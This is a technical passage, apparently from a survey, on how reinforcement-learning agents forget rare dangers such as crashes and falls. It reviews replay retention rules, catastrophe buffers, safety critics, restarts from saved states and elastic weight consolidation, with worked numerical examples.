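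Isele and Cosgun (2018), in *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning*, compared this rule with three others. Their agent learned to drive through five kinds of road junction in a traffic simulator, one after another, with 10,000 training experiences on each. At each decision, it chose whether to go or to wait. Besides a small buffer of recent experience, it had a long-term memory that kept one of the following:

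- the transitions with the largest TD errors
- those with the largest returns, positive or negative
- a random sample of everything so far
- a selection spread as evenly as possible over the states the agent had seen

With the first two rules, the agent forgot earlier junctions, as it did with an ordinary buffer of 1,000 transitions. With the random sample or the even spread, it remembered them and performed nearly as well as an agent that kept everything. The researchers suspect that large errors are a poor guide to what to keep because they mark what the network has not learned. They also point out that a memory of only high-return moments leaves out the steps that led to them. The same weakness may explain why replaying catastrophes more often did not help in Lipton and colleagues' experiments.

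The random sample comes from reservoir sampling. Once a buffer with room for C transitions is full, the agent stores its *i*-th transition with probability C/i, replacing a random entry. At any time, every transition the agent has experienced has the same chance of being in the buffer.

The car described earlier crashes 100 times in its first million steps and then drives safely until step ten million. By then, an ordinary buffer of a million transitions would contain no crashes, while a reservoir of the same size would still hold about ten. Reservoir sampling therefore slows the loss of old dangers, but ten in a million is the same share as 100 in ten million, so the agent replays crashes no more often than if it had kept everything.

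Small reservoirs can also lose a danger altogether. With room for 10,000 transitions, the car has about a 90% chance of having no crashes left at step ten million. Even the larger reservoir holds only one crash on average by step 100 million, and has a 37% chance of holding none. New dangers may never be stored, since a crash at step ten million has only a 10% chance of entering the larger reservoir. This is one reason to keep a separate buffer of recent experience. Isele and Cosgun found that an agent with only the long-term memory performed acceptably but less well.

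For skills that take up a large part of training, a small sample can be enough. In the pendulum task, de Bruin and colleagues found that a reservoir holding the equivalent of 50 episodes did as well as a buffer that kept all 3,000. Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, found something similar when they added replay to an algorithm that normally learns from rollouts. Half of the agent's training data was fresh and half was replayed. An extra term kept the network's outputs on the replayed half close to what they had been when the agent gathered the data. One network learned three tasks in a three-dimensional simulated world, in a repeating cycle. The table shows its average reward over the whole of training:

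| Training method | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| Replay, default buffer | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| Replay, buffer of 50 million | 30.82 | 7.99 | 18.21 |
| Replay, buffer of 5 million | 30.33 | 8.00 | 18.07 |

Shrinking the buffer to 5 million transitions barely changed the results. But each of the three tasks supplied a large share of the agent's experience, so even a small buffer can hold millions of examples of each. If a danger made up one transition in 100,000, a representative sample of 5 million would contain about 50 examples. The experiment does not show whether that would be enough to prevent forgetting.

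### Covering the state space

The fourth rule in the junction experiment gives rare states much more room. When the memory is full, the agent removes a transition that has many close neighbours there, which thins out crowded regions and keeps isolated ones. In Adventure Seeker, a memory of 1,000 transitions spread evenly over the hill would hold about 50 from the top 5%, even if the player had rarely been there in the past million turns.

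Isele and Cosgun tested this advantage by training an agent on right turns for 2,000 steps and then on a six-lane crossing for 25,000. The even spread preserved the agent's right-turn performance better than the random sample did, because it kept more right-turn examples. When the agent trained equally long on all five junctions, the random sample did slightly better.

The rule depends on a sensible measure of distance between states. On a version of the handwritten-digits task where the network learned two digits at a time, keeping an even spread did worse than usual, and the researchers blamed the distance measure. Two camera images of an empty road can differ greatly in their pixels, while a distant pedestrian may change only a few. Measuring distances is also slow. De Bruin and colleagues had earlier tried to keep an even spread directly, but judged that it took too much computation for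 all but small problems.

A substitute that takes less computation is to keep the transitions in which the agent strayed furthest from its usual action. When the agent made more decisions per second, this rule performed almost as well as the reservoir and better than the other methods that stored only part of the data. It suits dangers that the agent meets by exploring, but would tend to discard a crash that happened while the agent was following its usual policy.

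The junction experiment is the only comparison of retention rules described here in which crashes counted towards the result. But a trial counted as a failure if the car collided or took too long. A cautious agent that waits at every junction and a reckless one that hits other cars could have the same score, so the results don't show which rule prevented more collisions.

### Why isolated memories go wrong

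A coreset is a small set of transitions that stands in for a much larger one, and a reservoir is one way to build it. In *Endpoint Replay*, Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026) identify a weakness in coresets made of scattered transitions. In Q-learning, the target for a transition includes the estimated value of the next state. If the buffer has no transition that starts from that next state or a similar one, nothing corrects that estimate, and updates for other states can shift it.

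Suppose a reservoir keeps the transition that took the car from three steps before a crash to two steps before it, but has lost the next one. The estimated value of the state two steps before the crash can then drift upwards, and replaying the surviving transition teaches the car that the earlier state is also safer than it really is. Only the crash transition avoids this problem, because its target is a fixed penalty.

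Endpoint Replay keeps a small buffer of recent experience and compresses older experience into a chain as it leaves that buffer. With a step length of ten, each link stores a state, the action taken there, the discounted sum of the next ten rewards, and the state and action ten steps later. The next link starts from that later state, so the buffer always contains an update for every value that it uses as a target.

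The researchers tested the idea on 1,000 transitions from an agent that had learned Pinball, in which it steers a ball through obstacles. They reduced the data to about 100 transitions in two ways, either keeping scattered single steps or building a chain of transitions that each span ten steps, and trained a network on each set. The network trained on scattered steps diverged, while the one trained on the chain learned accurate values. In full training runs, Endpoint Replay matched the performance of a large buffer while using 10 to 50 times less storage, in Pinball and across 12 Atari games. It also outperformed reservoir sampling. The researchers make no claim about safety failures.

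The method's chain is meant to reach about as far back as a standard buffer while using less memory. A designer would have to use the saved memory for a longer chain to help the agent remember dangers for longer.

It also trains on the chain with an optimistic loss. The rewards in each link come from older and usually worse policies, so the loss gives more weight to outcomes above the current estimate than to those below it. An action with a 1% chance of a penalty of 100 and no reward otherwise has an average value of −1. If outcomes above the estimate get a weight of 0.9 and those below get 0.1, the learned value is about −0.11. The proof that the method finds the best policy assumes an environment without randomness, where this underestimate of the danger does not arise.

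### What a larger buffer costs

Fedus and colleagues found that the benefit of storing more experiences depends on the algorithm. A buffer ten times larger than usual improved the performance of Rainbow, which combines DQN with several later improvements, by 28.7%, but changed plain DQN's by only 0.1%. Zhang and Sutton (2017) had earlier found that a buffer can be too large as well as too small.

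Fedus and colleagues also separated the size of the buffer from the age of its contents. They measured age by the number of updates since the agent gathered its oldest transition. The table shows the median change in Rainbow's score on 14 Atari games, compared with its usual settings:

| Age of oldest data (updates) | Buffer of 100,000 | Buffer of 1 million | Buffer of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
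| 25 million | −75% | −77% | −55% |
| 2.5 million | −78% | −57% | +29% |
| 250,000 | −70% | 0% | +18% |
| 25,000 | −32% | +17% | not tested |

For a given buffer size, performance usually improved when the data was more recent. The researchers suggest that a better agent spends more time in the rewarding parts of a game and benefits from making accurate estimates there. The exception was the largest buffer, where limiting the data to the last 250,000 updates hurt performance in two games with very rare rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Rare dangers may pose a similar problem, since the agent also needs to remember events that its recent experience seldom contains.

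The table probably overstates the harm from old data. The researchers fixed the total number of updates, so at a given buffer size, an agent with older data also gathered less new experience. With a buffer of a million experiences and data up to 2.5 million updates old, the agent made ten times as many updates per step as usual and saw only a tenth as much of the game. Some of the 57% loss may come from this reduced experience.

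De Bruin and colleagues provide more direct evidence from control experiments. In one task, the agent positioned a steel ball on a track by adjusting four electromagnets. Agents trained on recent data outperformed those trained on all the data, even when the latter had much larger networks. The task needs very precise control in the states that the current policy visits, so fitting other states seems to interfere. But when the agent made decisions four times as often, the agents trained only on recent data did worst.

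De Bruin and colleagues suggest starting with a buffer that keeps everything, then trying one about as large as the number of steps the agent needed to reach 90% of its final performance. In the steel-ball task, this gave a buffer of 84,000 transitions out of 400,000, and further tuning halved that size. The advice makes sense for raising the score, but with a buffer this small, an agent that discards its oldest data first would lose its early failures soon after it became competent.

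These drawbacks come from filling the buffer with old experience of every kind. A few thousand old crashes would take up very little of it. They don't go out of date in ordinary Q-learning, because a transition records how the environment responded to an action, whatever policy chose that action. Multi-step targets like those in Endpoint Replay do go out of date, because they include rewards that depended on the old policy's later actions.

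### Event tables: reserved space for named events

Kompella and colleagues reserve part of the buffer for event tables, which hold chosen kinds of experience. The designer defines each event by a condition on the state, such as "the car has left the track", and a history length. When the agent reaches a state that meets the condition, it copies the transitions leading up to that state into the event's table. A default table receives all experience. Each table has its own capacity, evicts its oldest entries first, and supplies a fixed share of every batch.

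When a danger has its own replay table, only new examples of that danger can push out old ones. If a crash table has room for 10,000 transitions and stores the 50 leading up to each crash, it holds the run-up to about 200 crashes. If the car stops crashing, those 200 examples stay in the table for the rest of training. If 10% of each 256-transition batch comes from this table, every update includes about 26 transitions from the approach to a crash, however rare crashes have become.

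The table holds all the steps leading up to the impact, so it avoids the weakness of replaying the impact alone. Kompella and colleagues also expect little benefit from oversampling disconnected events.

The researchers designed event tables mainly to speed up learning, and their theorem covers events that a good policy reaches more often than the current one, such as goals or the gaps between rooms. It doesn't cover catastrophes, which a good policy reaches less often. The researchers do suggest that rare states with negative rewards could serve as events to prevent forgetting. The obstacle-course experiment described earlier supports this, but the researchers measured how many agents reached the goal and did not count deaths.

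A table can still lose variety. If a car starts running off the road on left-hand bends, records of these crashes could fill the table and push out every example of hitting a truck. Giving each kind of crash its own table would prevent this, but the designer has to list the kinds in advance, and any danger missing from the list gets only the default treatment.

### Oversampling makes rare accidents look common

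When the agent replays catastrophes more often than they happened, it can learn the wrong odds. Suppose an overtaking manoeuvre leads to a crash once in 1,000 attempts, with a penalty of 100 and no reward otherwise. Its correct value is −0.1. If the agent replays the crash 100 times as often as each of the 999 safe attempts, crashes make up 100 out of every 1,099 replays, or 9.1%. Q-learning averages over the replays, so the agent values the manoeuvre at −9.1. In general, if an outcome has probability *p* and the agent replays it *k* times too often, the agent learns the probability

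p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

In this example, the bias has the same effect as making the penalty 91 times larger. Some extra caution may be welcome, but an agent that overestimates every small risk this much might refuse to overtake, or even to drive.

The bias arises only when the same action in the same state can have different outcomes. If braking too late at a certain distance always causes a crash, replaying that crash 100 times more often helps the agent learn it sooner and remember it better, without changing the average outcome of braking late.

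Importance weights correct the bias by shrinking the updates from transitions that the agent draws too often. Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by

wᵢ = (1 / (N × P(i)))^β,

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer and P(i) is the probability of drawing transition *i*. They then divide all the weights by the largest one. With β at 1, the correction is complete. In the example, each crash update gets a hundredth of the weight of a safe one, which exactly cancels the extra replays, and the value returns to −0.1. With β at 0.5, a crash gets a tenth of the weight, so the agent learns as if it replayed crashes ten times too often and values the manoeuvre at about −1.

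Full correction also defeats the purpose of replaying crashes more often. The extra replays are meant to increase a rare danger's influence on the network's weights, but the correction returns that influence to one part in 1,000. Saxena and Scheinker found that their method performed the same as uniform sampling with full correction, so they dropped the correction. Schaul and colleagues still see a benefit, because many small updates disturb a network less than a few large ones. But they strengthen the correction during training, raising β from 0.4 or 0.5 to 1, so any extra weight on rare dangers fades as the agent improves and stops meeting them.

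De Bruin and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Using weights to correct for prioritized sampling helped significantly only where that sampling had made performance worse. When they also corrected for reservoir retention, which keeps early experience for longer, performance on the pendulum fell sharply. Reservoir retention doesn't distort the odds of any outcome, so the weights only reduced the influence of early experience, in effect making the buffer and the batches smaller. Retention by TD error does distort the odds, and correcting for it helped with the steel ball but not with the pendulum. De Bruin and colleagues think the weights removed both the distortion and the added variety of states, and that the pendulum agent needs that variety.

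A designer could correct the odds of a crash without reducing how often the manoeuvre is replayed. For overtaking, this means giving the crash a weight of 0.001/0.091, or about 0.011, and each safe attempt a weight of 0.999/0.909, or about 1.1. The value comes out at −0.1, and the manoeuvre keeps its larger share of training. This requires the true probability of a crash for each state and action. Kompella and colleagues describe a correction for event tables that counts how often each state and action occurred outside the event histories. Counting works in a small grid but not on a road, where no state occurs exactly twice. For continuous states, they suggest approximate weights, which they expect could slow learning. In their mildly random environments, they instead used longer histories so that the tables would also contain attempts that ended safely.

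## Separate stores of catastrophes and restarts from dangerous states

A catastrophe buffer holds only dangerous experience, so ordinary experience cannot push its contents out. Event tables reserve such space for training a Q-function, and Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer does so for a fear model. Other researchers have used protected stores to train a safety critic, raise the estimated cost of familiar dangers, keep a learned boundary from shifting, and choose where new episodes begin.

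### Four unsafe samples for every safe one

Ju and colleagues train a safety critic to predict falls by a simulated four-legged robot. States within *H* steps of a fall go into an unsafe buffer, and all others go into a safe buffer. Every training batch takes 80% of its samples from the unsafe buffer and 20% from the safe one, even when the robot rarely falls anymore.

The robot learns to walk with PPO, which doesn't store old experience, so the critic has to influence the policy. Five copies of the critic score each state, and the method averages the most pessimistic 40% of the scores. A filter then changes the robot's action by the smallest amount that keeps the predicted safety from dropping too fast. An extra term in PPO's objective pulls the policy's actions towards the filtered ones. If the policy drifts towards a kind of fall it has not met for a long time, the critic can push it back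 before the robot falls, provided the critic still recognizes the danger.

Training the critic on batches that are 80% unsafe makes it overestimate the risk of a fall. Suppose 1% of the states the robot has visited came shortly before a fall. The 80% batches multiply the odds of danger by about 400, so a state that leads to a fall once in 400 visits gets an unsafe score of 0.5. With half-and-half batches, a state would need a 1% risk to get that score. The distortion grows as the robot improves. Once only 0.1% of visited states come shortly before a fall, a score of 0.5 means about one fall in 4,000 visits. This may do little harm, because the filter mostly needs the critic to rank actions correctly, but any fixed threshold becomes stricter as training goes on.

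A sample taken *n* steps before a fall gets a weight of 0.95 to the power *n*, so with a horizon of 25 steps the earliest samples count for about 28% as much as the last. Ju and colleagues weight samples this way because labels are less certain further from the fall. The weighting also helps with a store of old data, because a state 25 steps before a fall may have led to it only under an early, unskilled policy, whereas a robot one step from the ground will fall whatever its policy.

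With the filter, the robot stayed up more often than plain PPO when the researchers added noise to its actions, pushed it or moved it to uneven ground. It also did better than PPO with a learned safety filter that looks only one step ahead. The researchers compared the critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor that labels states by their position in the episode:

| Terrain | Measure | Two-buffer critic | SafeFall |
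|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Flat | Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| Flat | Warning before a fall | 30 steps | 12 steps |
| Uneven | Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Uneven | Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Uneven | Warning before a fall | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The critic missed fewer falls but raised more than four times as many false alarms. Heavy sampling of unsafe states would produce this pattern, but so would the pessimistic average. SafeFall also uses different labels.

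None of these experiments tests the memory itself. Ju and colleagues did not train a critic from a single mixed buffer for comparison, try another ratio, or report how many states the buffers hold. They varied only the horizon. With *H* at 1, the filter reacted too late, and with *H* at 50, it intervened so often that the robot earned less reward and sometimes fell more. They recommend 25 steps, or half a second, although their list of settings gives 5. All the tests measured a finished policy under new disturbances, so they show that the system is robust, but not whether the unsafe buffer prevented any forgetting during training.

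### A memory that raises the cost of familiar dangers

An agent can also use a store of unsafe states without training a danger model. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called MICE, for memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation. The agent compares each new state with stored unsafe ones and receives an extra cost when they are similar.

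The method addresses the cost critic's tendency to underestimate cost in constrained reinforcement learning. Q-learning tends to overestimate reward because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates, and an agent that minimizes cost tends to underestimate cost for the same reason. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The lower estimate is 9 in three cases out of four and 11 otherwise, so it averages 9.5. The error spreads to earlier states through their update targets. Gao and colleagues compared cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimates in two standard algorithms, including the improved multiplier method of Stooke and colleagues.

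The memory stores states in which the agent incurred a cost. A fixed random matrix first compresses each state to fewer dimensions, which roughly preserves the distances between states. The intrinsic cost of a new state *s* depends on its 10 nearest neighbours *sᵢ* in the memory:

cᴵ = √( Σ K(f(s), f(sᵢ)) ), with K(x, y) = ξ / (‖x − y‖² + ξ),

where *f* is the compression and ξ is 0.001. An exact match contributes 1 to the sum, a neighbour at a distance of 0.1 contributes about 0.09, and one at a distance of 1 contributes 0.001. If all 10 neighbours are exact matches, the intrinsic cost is 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. The method then rescales these values and adds them to the cost critic's target:

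y = cᴱ + β cᴵ + γ Q_C(s′, a′),

where cᴱ is the cost from the environment, Q_C is the cost critic and β is a weight.

A permanent extra cost would make the critic too pessimistic, so the method adjusts β after each update:

β ← max(0, γⁿ (β − α ε / cᴵ)).

Here ε is the critic's current error, α is the learning rate and *n* counts the updates. If β is 1, α is 0.1 and cᴵ is 0.5, the bracket comes to 1.4 when the critic underestimates the cost by 2 and 0.6 when it overestimates by 2. The true cost is unknown, so the method estimates it from the costs that the current policy incurs. This works for situations the policy still meets, but it provides no correction when the critic forgets a danger that the policy has stopped visiting.

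The factor γⁿ shrinks the memory's influence toward zero. With γ at 0.99, the factor is below 0.7% after 500 updates. In the formula as printed, β also keeps the factors from every earlier update, so if the critic made no errors, β would fall to about 1% of its starting value within 30 updates. Gao and colleagues include γⁿ to prove that the critic converges to the correct costs. The proof assumes that the critic is a table, which does not forget.

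The memory is also short-lived. It keeps unsafe states only from the previous iteration's policy, because the researchers want it to match what the current policy is likely to do, although they named it after flashbulb memories, the vivid recollections of shocking events that people keep for years. If a policy completes a round of training without incurring any cost, the memory is almost empty for the next policy.

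In the experiments, this rarely mattered, because agents were allowed a cost of up to 25 per episode. The researchers trained agents on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, for ten million steps with six random seeds each. MICE exceeded the cost limit less than the other algorithms on the navigation tasks and stayed within it throughout training on the running tasks, with similar rewards. The paper reports these results only as learning curves, without totals, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

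Gao and colleagues got worse results when they replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant, adding 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimate everywhere. The reward fell each time, and the agent broke the limit more often with 5 than with 3. The benefit therefore depends on raising the cost in the right places, which the memory identifies. This is stronger evidence that a store of dangers helps than Ju and colleagues offer, though the stored states came from the last round rather than from long ago.

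Gao and colleagues also say that the memory helps with catastrophic forgetting, citing Lipton and colleagues, but they did not test this. The closest run used a limit of 0 on one navigation task, where a policy that obeys the limit encounters few unsafe states to store. The policy kept to the limit, but the researchers compared this run only with MICE at higher limits, so it doesn't show what the memory contributed.

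They also derive an upper bound on the cost after each policy update, and the intrinsic cost tightens it. The bound is the cost limit, minus the expected intrinsic cost, plus a term for how far the policy may move in one update. With their settings, this term is 1,400 times the largest expected increase in cost that the new policy causes in any state. If that increase is 0.1, the term is 140, more than five times the cost limit of 25, so the guarantee is too loose to be useful in practice.

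### Keeping a learned boundary in place

Peng and Billard use stored examples to keep later training from gradually erasing parts of their learned map of forbidden states. After each iteration, the method takes the states in the policy's latest trajectories that the map classifies as forbidden, ranks them by the map's confidence, and saves the top half, third or fifth, depending on the task. Later iterations train the map to keep rejecting these states, along with the new trajectories.

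The researchers considered storing whole trajectories, as an ordinary replay buffer does. A trajectory that breaks a rule usually consists mostly of permitted states, and no labels show which states broke it, so replaying every state as an example of forbidden behaviour would gradually make the forbidden area too large. Saving only the most suspicious states avoids this and takes less memory.

The map's own judgments determine which states are stored, so if it wrongly rejects a region early in training, states from that region may be stored and the map may go on rejecting them. Peng and Billard reduce this risk with a filter that admits a trajectory only if it earned at least as much reward as the expert, or 5% more in two of the three tasks. The filter excludes trajectories that reach unusual states because the agent performs poorly.

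They also forbid a state only if its score is low. A state that is equally common in the expert's data and the rejected data scores 0.5. In two of the tasks, the method forbids only states that score 0.2 or less, which are at least four times as common in the rejected data as in the expert's. In the circle-following task, the stored points lay inside the area that was actually forbidden. In the obstacle task, parts of the map stayed wrong, which the researchers blame on too few demonstrations.

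Permanent storage suits this problem better than most because the obstacle does not move and the expert's trajectories do not change, so an old example of a forbidden state stays accurate throughout training. In a walking task, stored examples of dangerous states can become outdated, because whether a robot can recover from a stumble depends on how well it has learned to walk.

### Restarts for learners that cannot replay

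PPO cannot train directly on a crash from a million steps ago, because its update assumes that the data came from a policy close to the current one. But it can start a new episode in the old situation and collect fresh data there with the current policy.

*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* tries this with a simulated car that has to reach a target without hitting the walls or another, randomly moving car. To reduce the periodic crashes described earlier, Ferguson and Law saved the simulator's state at the start of every episode. If the episode ended in a negative reward, they added that state to a catastrophe buffer. Each later episode began from a state in the buffer with probability *p*, and from an ordinary random state otherwise.

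The car then drove more cautiously, and a plot of the value the agent assigned to each position in the arena changed noticeably. But the average reward per episode did not improve. The researchers call their version naive and suggest that a better one might work. They do not report *p*, the size of the buffer or the number of crashes.

The missing crash count matters because average reward may not reflect a safety gain. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1, a crash gives −1, and an episode that ends without either gives about 0. Suppose the extra caution prevents five of the car's crashes in every 100 episodes but keeps it from reaching the target in five others. The average reward stays the same, although the car crashes less.

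The choice of starting states probably weakened the method too. Nothing has gone wrong yet at the start of an episode, and the crash may come much later, after the other car has moved at random. An untrained agent also crashes from almost anywhere. If a car crashes in 90% of its first 10,000 episodes and in 5% of the next 100,000, the buffer holds 9,000 starting states from the early episodes and 5,000 from the later ones. About two thirds of the restarts then begin in situations that may not be especially dangerous. Ferguson and Law describe no rule for removing a state once the agent can handle it.

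Restarting from a state saved a few steps before the crash would put the agent closer to the decision that mattered. However, the car's steering and throttle responses vary between episodes, and the policy infers them from earlier steps using a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. A mid-episode restart therefore has to restore the network's internal state as well as the simulator's, or the agent starts next to a danger without information about how the car handles.

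Replaying crashes more often makes rare accidents look common, but restarts avoid this because the simulator produces each outcome at its true rate from a restored state. If overtaking at some point on the road leads to a crash once in 1,000 attempts, it still does so when the agent starts there 100 times as often. The exception is a saved state that fixes a condition the agent cannot see, such as unusually weak brakes. The agent will then overestimate the danger for cars with normal brakes.

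In the earlier model of a rollout method, the probability of a dangerous action settled at 0.01, where the penalty balanced the upward drift from other updates. If restarts make the agent visit the danger state ten times as often, the penalty at first acts ten times as often, and the probability falls to 0.001. Outside training, the agent then fails a tenth as often per visit, but during training it fails as often as before because it makes ten times as many visits. Counting only training failures would hide the improvement, so the policy needs a separate test that begins from ordinary starting states.

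### Choosing restarts by what the agent has lost

A buffer of failed starts treats a situation the agent has mastered the same as one it has just forgotten how to handle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents RARE, a method that chooses restarts by regret, the gap between the best possible performance from a state and the agent's current performance.

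RARE keeps an archive of states that seem useful for learning. It adds a state if the agent's value estimate disagrees with what happened next, or if the state looks unlike anything the agent has seen. At regular intervals, RARE cuts the archive to a fixed size, keeping states that differ from one another, and runs the current policy many times from each one to measure, for example, how often it reaches the goal. The best possible performance is unknown, so RARE substitutes the best result that any earlier policy achieved from a nearby state. If no policy has been tested from a nearby state, it assumes a perfect score, which gives new states high priority.

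Suppose the agent once reached the goal from a sharp bend 90% of the time and now does so 40% of the time. The estimated regret is 0.5, and RARE starts many episodes there. If the agent still succeeded 90% of the time, the regret would be 0 and RARE would start few episodes there. A car one step from a wall at full speed also has a regret of 0, since no policy has ever avoided the crash from there, but a catastrophe buffer would keep returning to that position. Gros and colleagues present regret as a way to direct training toward states where the policy is far from optimal, but the estimate can also detect forgetting, because it rises whenever performance drops below an earlier best.

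Restarting from archived states can cause catastrophic forgetting of the original task. To prevent this, Gros and colleagues' method, RARE, multiplies the regret of archived states by a number ψ and that of ordinary starting states by 1 − ψ, where ψ is the agent's average performance from the ordinary starts, kept within set limits. If the agent succeeds from 30% of the ordinary starts, they get a weight of 0.7. If it succeeds from 80%, they get 0.2, and most of the training moves to the archive.

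On one map of Racetrack, a game in which a car has to reach a finishing line without hitting a wall, RARE reached the goal with a probability of 0.74. Go-Explore, which also returns to earlier states but does not choose them by regret, reached 0.65, and plain DQN reached 0.5. These results support choosing restart states carefully, but they are weaker evidence about remembering old dangers, because DQN's main trouble on this map was exploring too little of the track. The archive also does not give priority to failures, so it may drop a forgotten crash site when it shrinks.

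Repeated testing requires many episodes. By a standard statistical bound, estimating a success rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 740 episodes for each state, so an archive of 100 states would need 74,000 episodes at every evaluation. Restarts of any kind also require a simulator that can return to a saved state, or a second policy that can bring the agent back there. Using a second policy to put a real car back in front of a real truck would be dangerous.

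### What it costs to keep every danger

The most visible drawback is over-caution. Ferguson and Law observed it directly, and in the robot with the 50-step horizon it caused more falls. A store can make an agent more over-cautious because its share of training stays fixed while the real risk declines. In the MICE experiments, adding constant costs everywhere did not make the agent reliably safer.

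A small store can also lead a network to memorize its examples. Suppose a critic has 1,000 unsafe states and a million safe ones, and trains on batches of 256 with the ratio that Ju and colleagues use. Over 100,000 updates, it trains on each unsafe state about 20,000 times and each safe state about five times. It could learn to recognize only those 1,000 unsafe states and treat a slightly different fall as safe. Ju and colleagues penalize sharp changes in the critic's output and average over several networks, which both work against memorization. MICE compares distances and trains no network on its store, so it cannot overfit in this sense, but it can still miss a danger that differs from the stored ones. The constant ξ sets how similar a state must be to count as a known danger, and Gao and colleagues took its value from an earlier method for exploration.

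Stored dangers also go out of date. Suppose a car with worn tyres crashes whenever it brakes less than 40 metres from an obstacle. With new tyres it can stop in 25 metres, but its observations don't include the condition of the tyres, so the buffer still marks 30 metres as fatal. Deleting the old crashes would correct this, but the car would be likely to crash again once the new tyres wore down. Whether to discard old dangers therefore depends on whether the conditions that produced them can return, which the agent can seldom tell from its data.

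Some evidence supports discarding old examples. In the replay experiments described earlier, recent data usually trained better policies than old data, and MICE reduced violations with a memory that lasts one iteration. Gao and colleagues also limit how far each update can move the policy, so that the states in the memory remain the ones the next policy is likely to meet. They argue that an old danger far from the current policy's behaviour would add cost where it is not needed. This argument holds as long as the policy keeps meeting its dangers. Once it stops meeting a danger, a series of small updates can still carry it back to it.

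With a simulator, the designer can store a dangerous state permanently and refresh its label by running the current policy from it, as RARE does with its archive. A state that was fatal to a beginner is relabeled safe once the agent can escape from it, and dangerous again if the agent loses that skill. Without a simulator, labels cannot be refreshed this way and become outdated as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, filling the memory from existing recordings when unsafe experience is too expensive to collect, as in driving, and correcting for differences between the recorded data and the agent's own.

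### Which settings have evidence behind them

Most of the numbers that define these stores come from a single choice that worked:

| Setting | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe samples, Ju and colleagues | 80% | No other ratio tried |
| Size of the two buffers, Ju and colleagues | Not reported | None |
| Prediction horizon, Ju and colleagues | 25 steps | Better overall than 1, 10 or 50 |
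| Neighbours consulted, Gao and colleagues | 10 | Several values tried; more neighbours were safer but slower |
| Age of stored states, Gao and colleagues | One iteration | No longer memory tried |
| Share of forbidden states saved, Peng and Billard | 1/2, 1/3 or 1/5 | Better than no memory in one task of three by a clear margin; shares not compared |
| Probability of a restart, Ferguson and Law | Not reported | No gain in average reward over no restarts |

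The best-supported settings are the horizon and the number of neighbours, which determine how a method recognizes danger. There is almost no support for the settings that determine how long it remembers danger. In particular, none of these papers varied the number of stored catastrophes and measured how often the agent repeated old catastrophes.

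## Frozen policies, protected weights and outside blockers

The remedies so far put old dangers back into training. A designer can instead accept that dangers will disappear from the data and try to prevent the harm this causes. The simplest way is to stop training. The designer can also limit how much later updates change old behaviour, or add a separate guard that checks every action.

### Freezing the policy

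An agent whose weights no longer change cannot forget. In the Pong test described earlier, the frozen agent that always took its preferred action never attempted a catastrophe.

Freezing also preserves every mistake the policy still makes, so the designer has to choose a good checkpoint. Suppose 20 checkpoints each fail in 1 episode out of 100, and the designer tests each one for 100 episodes. About seven will show no failures by luck, so the designer should test the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes before trusting it.

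A frozen policy also cannot adapt. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated running robot that lost a leg, got it back and later lost the other one. Reward fell after each change, and the agents had to keep learning in order to recover. A policy frozen before the damage would have kept controlling the robot as if it had both legs.

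Some methods freeze only part of the network. Progressive Networks add new weights for each task and keep the old ones frozen, while PackNet freezes a subset of the existing weights after each task. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, point out that most such methods need to know which task the agent is facing. The driving agent has only one task, so there are no task boundaries for these methods to use.

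### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, lets every weight change but makes the important ones harder to move. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to attaching each weight to its old value with a spring. After the network has learned task A, training on task B minimizes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²,

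where L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θᵢ is a weight, θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ is the stiffness of the spring. It comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output depends on each weight:

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)² over samples from task A,

where p(y | x) is the probability the network gives to output y for input x.

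The formula has a Bayesian justification. The probability distribution over weights given task A's data contains everything learned about the weights from task A, and it serves as the starting belief for task B. The exact distribution is intractable, so EWC treats the weights as independent and approximates the distribution with a bell curve around each old weight, narrower for weights with a larger Fᵢ.

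The two-weight car from the first section shows that the spring preserves braking only if λ is large enough. Keeping speed was worth w₁ on the open road and w₁ + w₂ behind a truck, with w₁ at 4.0, w₂ at −0.5, and braking worth 3.8. Both weights matter equally behind a truck, so F is 1 for each. Open-road targets of 5.0 pull w₁ up, and the spring pulls it back until it settles at (5 + 4λ)/(1 + λ). With λ at 1, w₁ settles at 4.5, keeping speed behind a truck is worth 4.0, and the car stops braking. With λ at 3, w₁ settles at 4.25, keeping speed behind a truck is worth 3.75, and the car still brakes.

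However, the open-road value stays at 4.25 when it should be 5.0. Setting w₁ to 5.0 and w₂ to −1.5 would make both values correct, with the value behind a truck still at 3.5. EWC doesn't reach this solution because it penalizes each weight's movement separately, although the value behind a truck depends only on the sum of the weights.

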